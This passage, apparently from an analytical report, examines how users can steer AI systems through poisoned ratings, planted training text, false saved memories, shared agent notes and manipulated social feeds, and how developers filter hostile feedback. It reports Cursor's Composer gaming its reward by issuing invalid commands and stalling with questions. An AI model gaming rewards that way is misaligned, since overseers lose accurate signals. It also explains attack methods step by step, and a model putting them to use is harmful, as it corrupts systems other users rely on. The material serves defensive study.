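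None of this is evidence about what happened inside Tay. Cheruvu, Weeks and colleagues (2023) state in their slides presenting the study that the incident "resulted from dialog-based learning", but they cite only two newspaper reports for this claim. The experiment also involved no real people, and the researchers did not model the checks a company might run on suspicious accounts.

### Voting on answers someone else wrote

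The abuser in that study had an advantage because the chatbots learned to imitate its words. A developer who trains on ratings uses the model's answers instead, and users only decide which ones count as good.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how much harm a user can do by choosing only what to ask and how to vote, without writing the answers or touching the developer's data. Such an attack seems bound to fail, because if the model never makes a false claim, the attacker has none to vote for.

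The attacker gets around this with a prompt that makes a true answer and a false one about equally likely, such as one that asks the model to pick between them at random. The attacker then upvotes the false answer when it appears and downvotes the true one.

A version of the Lisbon bot shows why even odds help. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$, and training makes an answer more likely after a vote for it and less likely after a vote against it. A vote for the false answer raises $w$ by $\eta(1-p)$, and a vote against the true one raises it by $\eta p$. The false answer comes up with probability $p$ and the true one with probability $1-p$, so the average vote raises $w$ by

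$$p\cdot\eta(1-p) + (1-p)\cdot\eta p = 2\eta\,p(1-p)$$

This is largest when $p$ is one half, where it equals $0.5\eta$. If the false answer comes up only once in a hundred times, the average vote raises $w$ by about $0.02\eta$, or about a twenty-fifth as much. Votes also do little when the model already gives the false answer almost every time. Hillel and colleagues used more complicated methods, which also keep the model close to its original version. But they give the same reason for their design, which is that the false answer has to be common enough to reward, yet not so common that rewarding it changes nothing.

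So far, the votes have changed only how the model answers a strange request to choose at random. The attack is dangerous only if the preference carries over when other people ask the question normally, so Hillel and colleagues wanted the attacker's prompts to resemble the question those users would ask later.

The researchers tested whether models would follow such prompts. Among models with about 7 billion weights, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the false answer 47 per cent of the time and Zephyr-7B-beta 68 per cent. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5 gave it 43 per cent of the time. They did not retrain GPT-5, so this result shows only that it would produce answers for an attacker to vote on.

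### What the votes changed

In the main experiments, the researchers retrained Zephyr on 2,000 rated answers. The attacker supplied 200 of them, and the other 1,800 came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The researchers used a form of preference tuning called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which learns from individual answers marked good or bad, much like thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

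One set of false claims concerned a "wag", an animal the researchers had invented. Before the attack, Zephyr chose the false statement over the true one in 5 per cent of two-choice questions. Afterwards, this rose to 51 per cent, or 65 per cent if the attacker's prompts also included the target question. When the researchers put false answers directly into the training data, which an ordinary user could not do, the figure was 97 per cent.

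A model with no information about whether wags exist would get about half of these questions wrong by guessing. At 51 per cent, the votes may only have made Zephyr less certain that the animal was made up, without teaching it that the animal was real. That explanation is less plausible for the 65 per cent.

Fake financial news, such as a claim that the S&P 500 index of American share prices had fallen 9 per cent, gave a stronger result. Zephyr chose such false claims 34 per cent of the time before the attack and 80.7 per cent of the time after it in the main set-up. The figure was still 73 per cent when the researchers mixed 100 of the attacker's examples with 10,000 ordinary ones.

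Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues found with planted documents. Hillel and colleagues think this is because most ordinary ratings are about other things, so they do little to cancel the attacker's. But they tested at most a hundred ordinary examples for each poisoned one, and a large company may collect far more.

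Zephyr's score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning barely moved, so a developer who checked only such scores before releasing the update would have seen nothing wrong.

### Where the attack was weak

The attack was much worse at changing the model's answers to open questions, such as what a wag is, than at changing its choice between two prepared statements, which people rarely ask a chatbot to make. The researchers tried training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, with up to 40 per cent of them poisoned, but the model went back to its old answers on open questions about the invented animals and the news.

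The model gave false answers to open questions only in a preliminary run in which 5,000 of the 10,000 training examples were poisoned, and then only 16 per cent of the time. The researchers assume that enough votes would eventually overcome the model's earlier training. But an ordinary user is unlikely to supply half of a company's feedback, and this single run provides little evidence of what a smaller share could do at a larger scale.

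The attack worked much better with computer code. The attacker voted for code that didn't check whether a website was genuine, which would let someone intercept the data. With the usual 200 poisoned examples, Zephyr left out the check in 60 per cent of its answers to open coding requests. On two-choice questions it chose the insecure version 53 per cent of the time, again close to guessing, so the open requests are the better evidence.

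Hillel and colleagues suggest that the code was easier to change because the model could already write it both ways. The votes only had to make one version more common, whereas the wag required the model to drop one claim and adopt another. If they are right, voting works better for choosing among things a model already does than for teaching it new facts. Voting could still do harm, since many programmers would not notice a missing security check. The experiment covered only this one flaw and does not show that votes could make a model write insecure code in general.

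The training method also made a large difference. The researchers repeated the wag experiment with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which learns from pairs of answers, one preferred over the other. They report 11 per cent for the multiple-choice questions and 5 per cent for open ones, but do not make clear whether these are final rates or increases. They call the effects "comparable" to those under KTO, which is hard to accept because KTO gave 51 and 65 per cent on the same kind of question. The DPO result shows at most that the attack is not unique to KTO. The researchers did not test the arrangement OpenAI described for GPT-4o, in which user ratings are one of several reward signals.

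Finally, a script simulated the attacker's chat logs by assembling the poisoned examples from prepared statements and assigning the votes. The separate check on prompts suggests that real chats could supply similar answers, although Zephyr often added text of its own. But the attack was not tested on a live service whose developer trains on users' votes. One person could manage two hundred chats, so it is plausible that a single user could carry out the attack if the developer trains on a small, unfiltered set of ratings. The attack is untested against developers who remove suspicious votes or limit how many each account can cast.

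### An attacker who writes both answers

A year earlier, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, had studied an attacker with much more access, who could add complete preference pairs to the developer's data, both writing the answers and choosing which one was marked as better. The aim was to make a model mention a chosen subject, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees, and portray it positively or negatively.

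The developer in the experiment trains the language model to imitate the winning answer in each pair, and uses the same pairs to train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. The language model then writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the developer trains the language model on the chosen answers. The researchers repeated this last stage three times.

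Poisoned pairs made up 1 to 5 per cent of the data. The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of subject, sentiment and dataset, with success defined as mentions that kept rising and reached at least 10 per cent of answers. In 10 of the 12 positive cases, the model praised the subject in at least 95 per cent of its answers, even to unrelated questions. Negative publicity was harder to induce, and in five cases the model produced it in at most 3 per cent of answers.

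The repeated selection explains how so little data could have such a large effect. If the reward model scores answers that mention Coca Cola slightly higher, those answers are selected more often, the language model learns to write more of them, and the next round of candidates contains even more.

Baumgärtner and colleagues also estimated that an attacker who could corrupt only the reward model would probably succeed only if the untouched language model already mentioned the subject favourably in more than about 5 per cent of its answers. A user who can only vote is in much the same position, which is why the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* needs prompts that bring up the false answer.

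Conversely, a clean reward model mostly did not favor the poisoned answers until they were a majority. Developers could therefore weaken the attack by training the two models on data from different sources.

These results come from one language model with 11 billion weights, and the attacker's access makes them a poor guide to what users can do by rating answers. But some ordinary users may have that kind of access without realising it. One of the two datasets came from Reddit, where users both write replies and vote on them. If a developer collects new data from a public forum, a group of its members could supply both answers in a preference pair. The researchers did not test this; they generated the poisoned answers with another language model and added them directly to the data.

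### Contradicting what a model already knows

Developers can also keep a model up to date by continuing its original training on newly collected text. This gives outsiders a way to influence the model without using the chatbot, since anyone can publish a web page that might be collected.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested how much repetition it takes to replace a fact that a model knows. They continued training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on text about 52 facts. Some passages stated the fact correctly, and the rest gave a plausible wrong answer, for example that the fastest animal is the tiger.

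When 10 per cent of the passages were false, the models gave the planted answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. When 50 per cent were false, they gave it 27 to 33 per cent of the time. The figure passed 55 per cent only when at least 90 per cent of the passages were false. The paper's abstract makes the effect look larger, because it gives the 55 per cent figure for all cases where at least half the passages were false.

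This attack looks much harder than planting a backdoor with 250 documents, because the models had learned the right answers before the experiment and the remaining true passages kept repeating them. The percentages are shares of a small collection that contained only these facts, so an attacker would need to write a large part of the new text about one fact, not half the web. That is difficult for the capital of France and perhaps easy for an obscure company.

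Less reassuringly, the largest model was the most affected when nearly all the passages were false, and about 64 per cent of its answers were the planted ones. Familiar, concrete facts also changed more than specialised ones, so long exposure to a fact does not necessarily protect it.

### Products that retrain within hours

These attacks matter only if developers train on what users do. The clearest published example of this training is Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models.

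Cursor's Tab feature suggests the next edit while a programmer types, which the programmer can accept or ignore. Cursor turns these choices into rewards and retrains the model on them (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). In September 2025, Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next step. Cursor calls this online learning, but Tab handles about 33 million requests every two hours at that rate, so the process is closer to training on frequent batches than to updating after each message.

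In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, a model for longer programming tasks. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company collects billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from users' interactions, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version for serious declines before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several versions in a day.

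Cursor regards this as unusual. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote that most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid ratings and release a new model every few months. This is a company describing its competitors, but it fits OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, which reached users as a single release. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that developer feedback drives the models behind its Copilot code suggestions, but that could mean anything from live retraining to engineers reading comments. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* offers a public recipe for training a coding model on accepted and rejected suggestions, which makes the method easier to copy.

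### How much could a user move Cursor's models?

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of Tab's reward that makes it possible to estimate this. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a certain kind of suggestion with probability $a$, the average reward for showing it is

$$0.75a - 0.25(1-a) = a - 0.25$$

The model therefore learns to show a suggestion only if users accept it more than a quarter of the time.

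Suppose honest programmers accept a suggestion of insecure code 20 per cent of the time. The average reward is −0.05, so the model learns to stop suggesting it. Now suppose that one in ten of the people who see the suggestion are outsiders who always accept it. The overall acceptance rate rises to 28 per cent and the average reward to +0.03, so the model learns to keep suggesting it. The reward would become positive once outsiders made up a little over 6 per cent of the people who see the suggestion.

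Six per cent could be thousands of people for a common suggestion, but only a handful for a rarely used programming library. Like the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis*, these outsiders can write the surrounding code that prompts the suggestion, but not the suggestion itself.

The real system would be harder to steer. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain note that the actual reward is more complicated, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write that Composer's training signal is so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress. A few votes on a rare subject might be lost in that noise. If they did change the model, the tests before release might not detect it, just as the general test didn't detect the effect on Zephyr.

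Training has already exposed weaknesses in Composer's rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail a task, which avoided a bad score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor corrected both problems. There is no sign that any user wanted either behavior, but a person who works out how a reward rule operates may be able to exploit it deliberately.

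Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people judge the results, because those people are trying to get work done. This is a good argument about a model that cheats its users, but it does not apply to users who reward bad code on purpose.

Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. With fewer users, each person's behaviour would count for more, although any damage would presumably stay within that organisation.

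### Has it happened to a real product?

The cases people usually cite do not show outsiders deliberately retraining a released language model. Tay may only have repeated what users dictated. In OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o, ordinary users rated answers they liked, with no organized campaign. Spammers did try to mislead Gmail's filter with false reports, but that filter sorts email rather than generating text, and Google did not disclose whether any attempt changed it. Neither of Cursor's posts mentions users trying to steer its models.

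Outsiders would struggle to prove that users' votes had changed a model. They might notice that a coding assistant had begun to prefer a strange library, but the developer could have changed the training data, the instructions or the model that week. An investigator would need to know who voted for what, and to train the same model with and without the suspicious votes. Only the developer can do that, and it has little commercial reason to publish the result.

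## Can users steer a system whose weights never change?

Users can steer a system with fixed weights if it reads text or records they can influence. In experiments, planted documents made assistants save false memories that changed their advice in later conversations, and planted posts gradually took over what a social-media agent saw. This can be much easier to undo than training, but only if someone can find what to delete.

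### Where the influence sits

A chatbot's answer, $y$, often depends on more than the question, $q$. Before the model runs, other software may search a store, $M$, and add whatever looks relevant:

$$y = f_w\big(q,\; R(q, M)\big)$$

Here $f_w$ is the model with weights $w$, and $R$ is the program that picks entries from the store. Suppose someone falsely writes in a travel bot's store that Oslo's airport is closed until June. The weights haven't changed, but the bot now recommends Lisbon whenever it reads that entry.

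Which users' answers change depends on the stored data the system uses. An assistant's saved memories usually belong to one user. An agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, may keep notes on how it handled earlier tasks and use them for everyone. A bot on a social network may retrieve other people's posts, and a recommendation system uses an account's past likes to choose what it shows next.

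| Where the influence sits | Who can write to it | How long it lasts | Whose answers it changes | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | The user, or an outsider whose page or link the assistant opens | Until someone deletes the entry | Usually one user's | Delete the entry and any copies |
| Shared notes | Any user whose tasks the agent records | Until someone deletes the note | Anyone's whose task retrieves the note | Delete the note and any copies |
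| Retrieved posts | Anyone who can post | As long as the system can retrieve the post | Anyone's whose question or thread brings it up | Delete the post or stop retrieving it |
| Recommendation history | The account, by liking posts; outsiders indirectly, by supplying posts to like | Until newer likes replace the old ones | Usually one account's | Clear the history and delete the planted posts |
| Weights | Anyone whose data or ratings the developer trains on | Until later training reverses it | Potentially every user's | Retrain or restore an earlier copy |

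### False memories about one user

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an outsider could plant a false memory in an assistant without talking to it. The outsider controls only a document that the user asks the assistant to read. The document contains text meant to make the assistant save something untrue, such as that the user prefers a certain brand. The researchers then started a new conversation without the document to see whether the false memory affected it.

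The researchers tested 700 combinations of document and false memory on six models. In 500 of them, the memory concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, or how the assistant should talk. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8 per cent of these, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant, saved 64.2 per cent. The other 200 were meant to make the assistant do something, such as handle files in a certain way. GPT-5.5 saved 91.5 per cent of those, and Sonnet saved 6.5 per cent.

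The memories had little effect unless the user asked about something related. In the tests of preferences and beliefs, the program that selected memories retrieved the false one for 90 to 95 per cent of related questions and 3 to 8 per cent of unrelated ones. Once a model had read the false memory, the memory influenced 42 to 85 per cent of related conversations and at most 6 per cent of unrelated ones.

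The attack succeeds only if all three steps work, so its success rate is roughly the product of theirs. For GPT-5.5 and a related question, that is $0.998 \times 0.92 \times 0.54$, or about 0.50. The researchers reported combined rates for related questions of 41.0 to 73.9 per cent, depending on the model.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack on public websites, where ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 tests. But they chose these tests from attacks that had already succeeded, so the result shows that the attack works on real products but doesn't show how often a new attempt would succeed.

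Each false memory affects one person, but a single web page can plant the same memory in many people's assistants. Microsoft (2026) found that some companies had tried this as a form of advertising by hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking the button sends the visitor's assistant a prompt telling it to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

Microsoft identified over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Search Engine Journal reported that the companies were real businesses rather than scammers. These figures count attempts and don't measure how many assistants saved the instruction or later acted on it.

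### Notes that strangers share

An ordinary user can do more damage if an agent keeps one memory for everyone. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on agents that saved past requests along with the reasoning used to answer them, then retrieved similar records to use as examples for new requests. The attacker could only type requests and read the replies.

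In one example, an attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's prescriptions. The attacker asks about A while falsely claiming that A's data are now stored under B. The agent reasons from this claim and saves the exchange. When another user later asks about A, the agent retrieves the saved exchange, follows the same reasoning and looks up B.

The researchers tested agents for medical records, online shopping and general questions. On average, 98.2 per cent of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and 76.8 per cent of attacks produced the intended reasoning when the victim asked a question. The agents ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

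The attack depends on the shared memory. Dong and colleagues cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example of shared memory, but that setting lets OpenAI train on a user's conversations and doesn't place one user's saved memories in another user's chats.

Still, developers are working on memory shared between users. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes a system that pools useful experience from different users while keeping their preferences separate, and its authors call for consent and safeguards in real use. This separation would keep one user's preference for Lisbon from affecting others, but a false lesson, such as that Oslo's booking sites always fail, might still spread because it looks like experience rather than a preference.

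Shared notes can also cause problems by accident. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how information that is valid for one user can spoil another user's results.

### Grok and the posts it read

On 8 July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts on X (formerly Twitter). xAI's explanation did not involve the bot learning from users, though Tay was the obvious comparison.

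In a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot" and said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. For 16 hours, outdated code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. xAI said it had since removed the code. It also said Grok had mistakenly received instructions such as one telling it that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct.

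The instructions came from xAI and the posts came from users. An instruction to be offensive could make Grok reply offensively even to a harmless post. Without such an instruction, a bot that takes its lead from the posts around it could still produce an offensive reply if extremists wrote those posts. Both could also have contributed, with the instructions making Grok more likely to go along with what it read.

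xAI could separate these effects by asking the same model the same questions with and without the changed instructions and with and without the extremist posts, in all four combinations. It published no figures showing how much each contributed.

Musk put more of the blame on users. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, he wrote the day after the posts that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to "be manipulated". But a request a user types to a bot is different from an old post the bot happens to read, and xAI's statement did not describe a campaign to influence Grok.

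If xAI's account is correct, nobody had retrained Grok's weights on the extremist posts, because removing the code would not have undone such training. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reported that Grok's X account was frozen that Tuesday evening while people could still use the chatbot privately. If the X account and the private chatbot used the same model, this also suggests that the fault was in the X bot rather than the model.

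This evidence isn't conclusive, because the explanation comes from the company responsible and outsiders can't check its code. Musk had also promoted an update to Grok a few days earlier, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, so xAI may have changed the model around that time for other reasons. Grok posted that the offensive replies were an error "from an earlier model iteration", but this is weak evidence, since a chatbot may have no information about what caused its errors.

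The resemblance to Tay can't show what caused Grok's output either, because instructions, retrieved posts, stored phrases and retrained weights can all lead to the same offensive sentence. The 16 hours reported in both cases aren't comparable, since Tay was online for that long, while for Grok the figure is how long a faulty update was active.

### A feed that follows its own likes

An outsider can also influence what a system reads next. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, studied an AI agent that runs a person's social-media account and likes posts on their behalf. The simulated platform gives each post, $p$, a score:

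$$s(p) = \mathrm{sim}(p,u)\left(1 + \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{q \in L} \mathrm{sim}(p,q)\right)$$

The first part measures how well the post matches the user's profile, $u$. The part in brackets raises the score of posts that resemble the account's five most recent likes, $L$. A similarity of 1 is a perfect match.

Suppose an ordinary post matches the profile at 0.80 and a planted one at 0.70, so the ordinary post ranks higher at first. The agent then likes five posts with a similarity of 0.95 to the planted post and 0.65 to the ordinary one. The ordinary post now scores $0.80 \times 1.65 = 1.32$ and the planted one scores $0.70 \times 1.95 = 1.365$, so the planted post now ranks higher.

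An outsider who knows the profile can use this to build a chain of groups of posts. The first group matches the profile closely, and each later group matches it a little less but resembles the group before it. As the agent likes posts in one group, the next group moves up the ranking. The outsider can publish all the posts at once and then do nothing more.

The chain can't lead just anywhere, though. Suppose the weakest ordinary post on the platform's shortlist matches the profile at $m$. By the end of the chain, the recent likes are almost identical to the planted posts, so a planted post with a match of $x$ scores about $2x$. If ordinary posts are spread evenly around the profile, the competing ordinary post scores about $m(1+mx)$. The planted post stays on the shortlist if

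$$2x \ge m(1+mx), \quad\text{or}\quad x \ge \frac{m}{2-m^2}$$

With $m = 0.8$, the planted posts can drift down to a match of about 0.59 but no further.

Xing and colleagues tested the attack on 50 user profiles, with 2,000 ordinary posts and 200 planted ones in five groups. In each of 400 rounds, the platform showed the agent ten posts chosen at random from the 100 with the highest scores. They tried six language models as the agent.

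Posts from the last group first filled half the feed after an average of 179 to 247 rounds, depending on the model. Of the 200 planted posts, 48 to 68 reached the shortlist even though their match to the profile was too weak to get them there on its own. The agents liked 32 to 57 of these.

The agents didn't have to prefer the planted posts for this to work. DeepSeek V4 Pro liked about 12 or 13 per cent of planted posts and 12 per cent of ordinary ones, but planted posts still came to fill half its feed.

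The researchers also tested OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, and restarted it every round so that it remembered nothing. Planted posts still made up a large part of its feed. Neither the model nor the agent's memory had changed, so the influence lasted only through the platform's record of likes.

Some of the drift might have happened anyway, because the platform stopped showing posts the agent had already liked, which made room for poorer matches. But when the researchers gave recent likes more weight, the later groups appeared sooner, as expected if the likes were driving the change.

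The set-up favoured the attacker. One post in 11 was planted, all the planted posts targeted one known person, and the platform ignored how popular or recent posts were. The planted posts were mostly reworded versions of ordinary ones, so the experiment shows how an outsider could take over an agent's feed, but not whether this would change the agent's opinions.

### What MITRE calls context poisoning

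MITRE's catalogue of attacks lists Tay as a case of data poisoning and has a separate category for influence through what a model reads. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* defines this as manipulating the context an agent's language model uses to influence its answers or actions. An attacker can do this by getting the model to save an instruction or preference in its memory, or by writing messages in a thread that the model will reread before later replies.

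The false memories and the "Summarize with AI" buttons clearly belong in this category. Grok's case is less clear, because the definition requires an adversary, and a bot can pick up extremist views from posts that nobody wrote to influence it. *The Like Trap* describes an adversary, but one who reaches the agent's context indirectly, through the platform's recommendations.

If Tay stored users' phrases without training on them, "context poisoning" would describe what happened better than "data poisoning", although MITRE defined the former term for agents built on language models. Whoever repairs the system needs to know which occurred, because retraining the model won't remove a stored phrase, and deleting the phrase won't fix weights already trained on it.

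### Do fixed weights solve the problem?

Fixed weights have a real advantage, because a developer can delete an entry from a store without disturbing the rest.

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well deletion works by running ten models on 1,227 cases in which an attacker had planted material in an agent's memory. Without defences, the agents gave the attacker's answer 62.55 per cent of the time on average. Deleting the planted material returned 95.7 per cent of these answers to normal when a single entry caused the harm, 88.9 per cent when the attacker had split the message across several entries, and 92.2 per cent when the entry took effect only in certain situations.

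But the researchers knew which entries to remove because they had planted them, whereas a developer would have to find them first. An attacker might split an entry into notes that each look harmless alone, such as one stating that a company has two servers, another that the new one is faster, and a third with the attacker's address for it. Checking entries for consistency before saving them cut the attacker's success from 45 to 5 per cent for single entries, but only from 52 to 23 per cent for split ones and from 77 to 28 per cent for those that lay dormant.

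Some attacks are easier to stop. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that one earlier attack works only if the agent saves the same text hundreds of times, so a system that removes duplicates would prevent it.

Microsoft advises people to review their assistant's saved memories regularly and delete unwanted ones, according to The Decoder. This is sensible for personal memories, since users can recognise false statements about themselves. It would work less well for shared notes, because a user may not know whether a stranger's note about Oslo's booking sites is true.

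A developer who can't find the planted entries could wipe the whole store, but would lose everything useful in it. *memorywire* (2026) uses a score for clean-up methods that takes this into account:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2EK}{E+K} \times R$$

Here $E$ measures how much of the planted material the method removes, $K$ how much useful material it keeps, and $R$ how well it prevents the planted material from coming back. Wiping the store makes $K$ zero and doing nothing makes $E$ zero, so both score zero.

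The developers of *memorywire* planted 30 entries in a memory store and compared seven methods for cleaning it. The best method deleted everything from untrusted sources and scored 0.64, though the developers were testing their own tool on a benchmark they had built. Apart from wiping the store, no automatic method removed instructions embedded in a true and useful memory from a trusted source, because deleting the instruction also meant deleting the memory.

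Deleting the original entry may also leave copies. If an agent has repeated the false note about Oslo's airport in a summary, the summary can still mislead the agent after someone deletes the note. *MemoryDojo* (2026), another test of planted memories, notes that an agent can retrieve planted material in later sessions, with cumulative effects.

*MemCut* (2026) found a related problem with private facts that a system was supposed to forget. After the researchers deleted the user's original disclosure, the fact could still be recovered from what remained in 85 to 99 per cent of cases. When they also searched for related entries and deleted those, it could still be recovered in 48 to 86 per cent of cases. These facts had left clues across many conversations, so a planted lie that appears only once should be easier to remove.

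A developer can restore an earlier copy of the store without finding each harmful entry, just as they can restore earlier weights without knowing which examples did the damage. But the developer has to know roughly when the first harmful entry was saved, which is difficult if it had no effect for months, and users lose whatever the system has saved since the copy was made.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories more freely helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. If a developer later trains the model on conversations that a planted entry has influenced, the effect can pass into the weights and remain after the entry is deleted.

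## Can a developer learn from helpful users and ignore hostile ones?

A developer can improve a chatbot with data from its users even when some are hostile, as Meta did in 2022. Filters work fairly well against people who each send a lot of bad feedback, but badly on subjects where hostile users outnumber everyone else. They also discard feedback from honest people who disagree with the model.

### Meta's BlenderBot 3

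In August 2022, Meta put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion weights, on a public website for adults in the United States so that it could use their conversations and ratings to improve the bot. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) wrote that they expected some users to be hostile, and cited Tay as an example.

Shuster and colleagues described their plan as continual learning, but said that training would take place "in successive large batches" and never online. Training in batches gave Meta time to inspect and filter the data and test each new version, and Meta could return to the old version if the new one went wrong. The team also planned to filter the data by user and publish comparisons between each new version and earlier ones.

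The bot also had protections that didn't depend on training. A safety classifier, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe, and a list of keywords checked both the user's message and the bot's draft reply. If either looked unsafe, the bot changed the subject. These checks could have stopped a "repeat after me" attack like the one on Tay if they had recognised the dictated sentence as abusive.

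Users could give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and choose a reason for a thumbs-down, such as the reply being rude or off topic. Meta still had to work out which ratings to trust.

### One conversation in four

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the bot's first three and a half months. It classed 60,128 of them, about 26 per cent, as adversarial because the safety classifier flagged more than 5 per cent of the messages in each.

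They called this split "relatively arbitrary". A single flagged message was enough for a conversation of fewer than 20 messages to count as adversarial, so the label could cover someone who swore once about traffic. Still, paid workers judged 23 per cent of users' messages in the adversarial conversations to be inappropriate, compared with 4.8 per cent in the others.

A hostile conversation is not evidence of coordination, because thousands of people can read the same news story and separately decide to provoke a chatbot. Xu and colleagues noticed that many people who arrived after the launch wanted to talk about divisive politics, or about Meta and its chief executive. People who saw a small advertisement before the launch, before any press coverage, were much less hostile. Better evidence of coordination would be shared instructions, like those on the message board where people discussed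 Tay, or many accounts suddenly sending the same unusual wording.

Hostile users can also give honest ratings. The table shows how often paid workers judged the bot's replies good, grouped by the user's rating.

| User's rating of the reply | Good replies, standard conversations | Good replies, adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs-up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Thumbs-down, "off topic" | 38.8% | 35.6% |

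In adversarial conversations, a thumbs-up was a weak sign of a good reply, because the workers liked replies with a thumbs-up only slightly more often than unrated ones. A complaint that the bot had wandered off topic was about as informative as in other conversations. A developer who discarded every rating from a hostile conversation would lose many useful complaints.

### What improved the next version

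Meta used the data to train BlenderBot 3x, an updated version of the bot. It first trained a reward model to label replies as good or bad. When trained on 94,428 user ratings, the reward model agreed with paid workers 80.7 per cent of the time. Removing users whose ratings often conflicted with a model's predictions raised agreement to 82.0 per cent. Training the reward model on only 22,928 judgements from paid workers instead gave 88.8 per cent agreement.

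The comparison favours the paid judgements because the test also came from paid workers. Even so, buying a modest amount of trusted data helped far more than filtering a large amount of doubtful data. Combining the filtered user ratings with the judgements Meta had bought gave 89.2 per cent, only slightly better than those judgements alone.

Meta then used the reward model to label the bot's past replies as good or bad, and trained the bot to produce more good replies and fewer bad ones. It repeated this three times, and left out positive examples from users whose conversations also contained unsafe ones. Paid workers judged 94.4 per cent of BlenderBot 3x's replies good, compared with 85.3 per cent for the original.

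This shows that a developer can improve a bot with data from a public that includes many hostile people. But the comparison used 213 conversations that Meta had judged safe, so it doesn't show how well the new bot handled provocation. Xu and colleagues also did not train an unfiltered version, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from ignoring hostile users.

They did test some alternatives on a smaller model with 3 billion weights. Training it to imitate the users' side of the conversations lowered its reward-model score from 82.9 to 79.0 per cent. The chatbots that turned abusive in Weeks and colleagues' experiment had also learned by imitating users.

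Training on the labelled replies improved the smaller model's ordinary conversation but did not make the model safer. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2 to 59.8 per cent. Xu and colleagues then trained it to answer unsafe messages with one polite sentence suggesting a change of subject. Its replies were safe 99.4 per cent of the time, but it also used the sentence in ordinary conversations, and its quality score fell from 90.4 to 39.7 per cent. They fixed this by varying the sentence and training the model not to use it when the conversation was harmless.

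### Simulated trolls

Meta's method of filtering by user came from an experiment called SafetyMix. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a safety classifier on messages that users had labelled as safe or unsafe, even though some of those users were lying.

The researchers took messages whose correct labels they knew and assigned about ten to each simulated user. Half of the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly. The other half were trolls. Ordinary trolls reversed the correct label 80 per cent of the time, so about 40 per cent of all the labels were wrong.

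The filters had to find the wrong labels without knowing who the trolls were:

1. Divide the training messages into several parts.
2. For each part, train a model on all the other parts and have it predict the labels in the part it hasn't seen.
3. Compare these predictions with the labels that users gave.
4. Discard single messages where the two disagree, or everything from a user whose labels disagree too often, or both.
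5. Train the final classifier on what is left.

Predicting each part from the others is called cross-validation. It is used because a model trained on a troll's label could memorise it.

If the model's predictions are right 80 per cent of the time, it will disagree with a helper on 20 per cent of messages and with a troll on 68 per cent. A filter that judges single messages would therefore discard a fifth of the helpers' messages and keep about a third of the trolls'. A filter that instead discards every user who disagrees with the model on at least five of ten messages would catch about 94 per cent of the trolls and lose only about 3 per cent of the helpers. This assumes that the model's mistakes are spread randomly among users, which is often false.

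The table gives the final classifier's error rate in the real experiment, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Method | No trolls | Trolls who reverse most labels | Trolls who call everything safe | Trolls who send only unsafe text, labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Discard single messages | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
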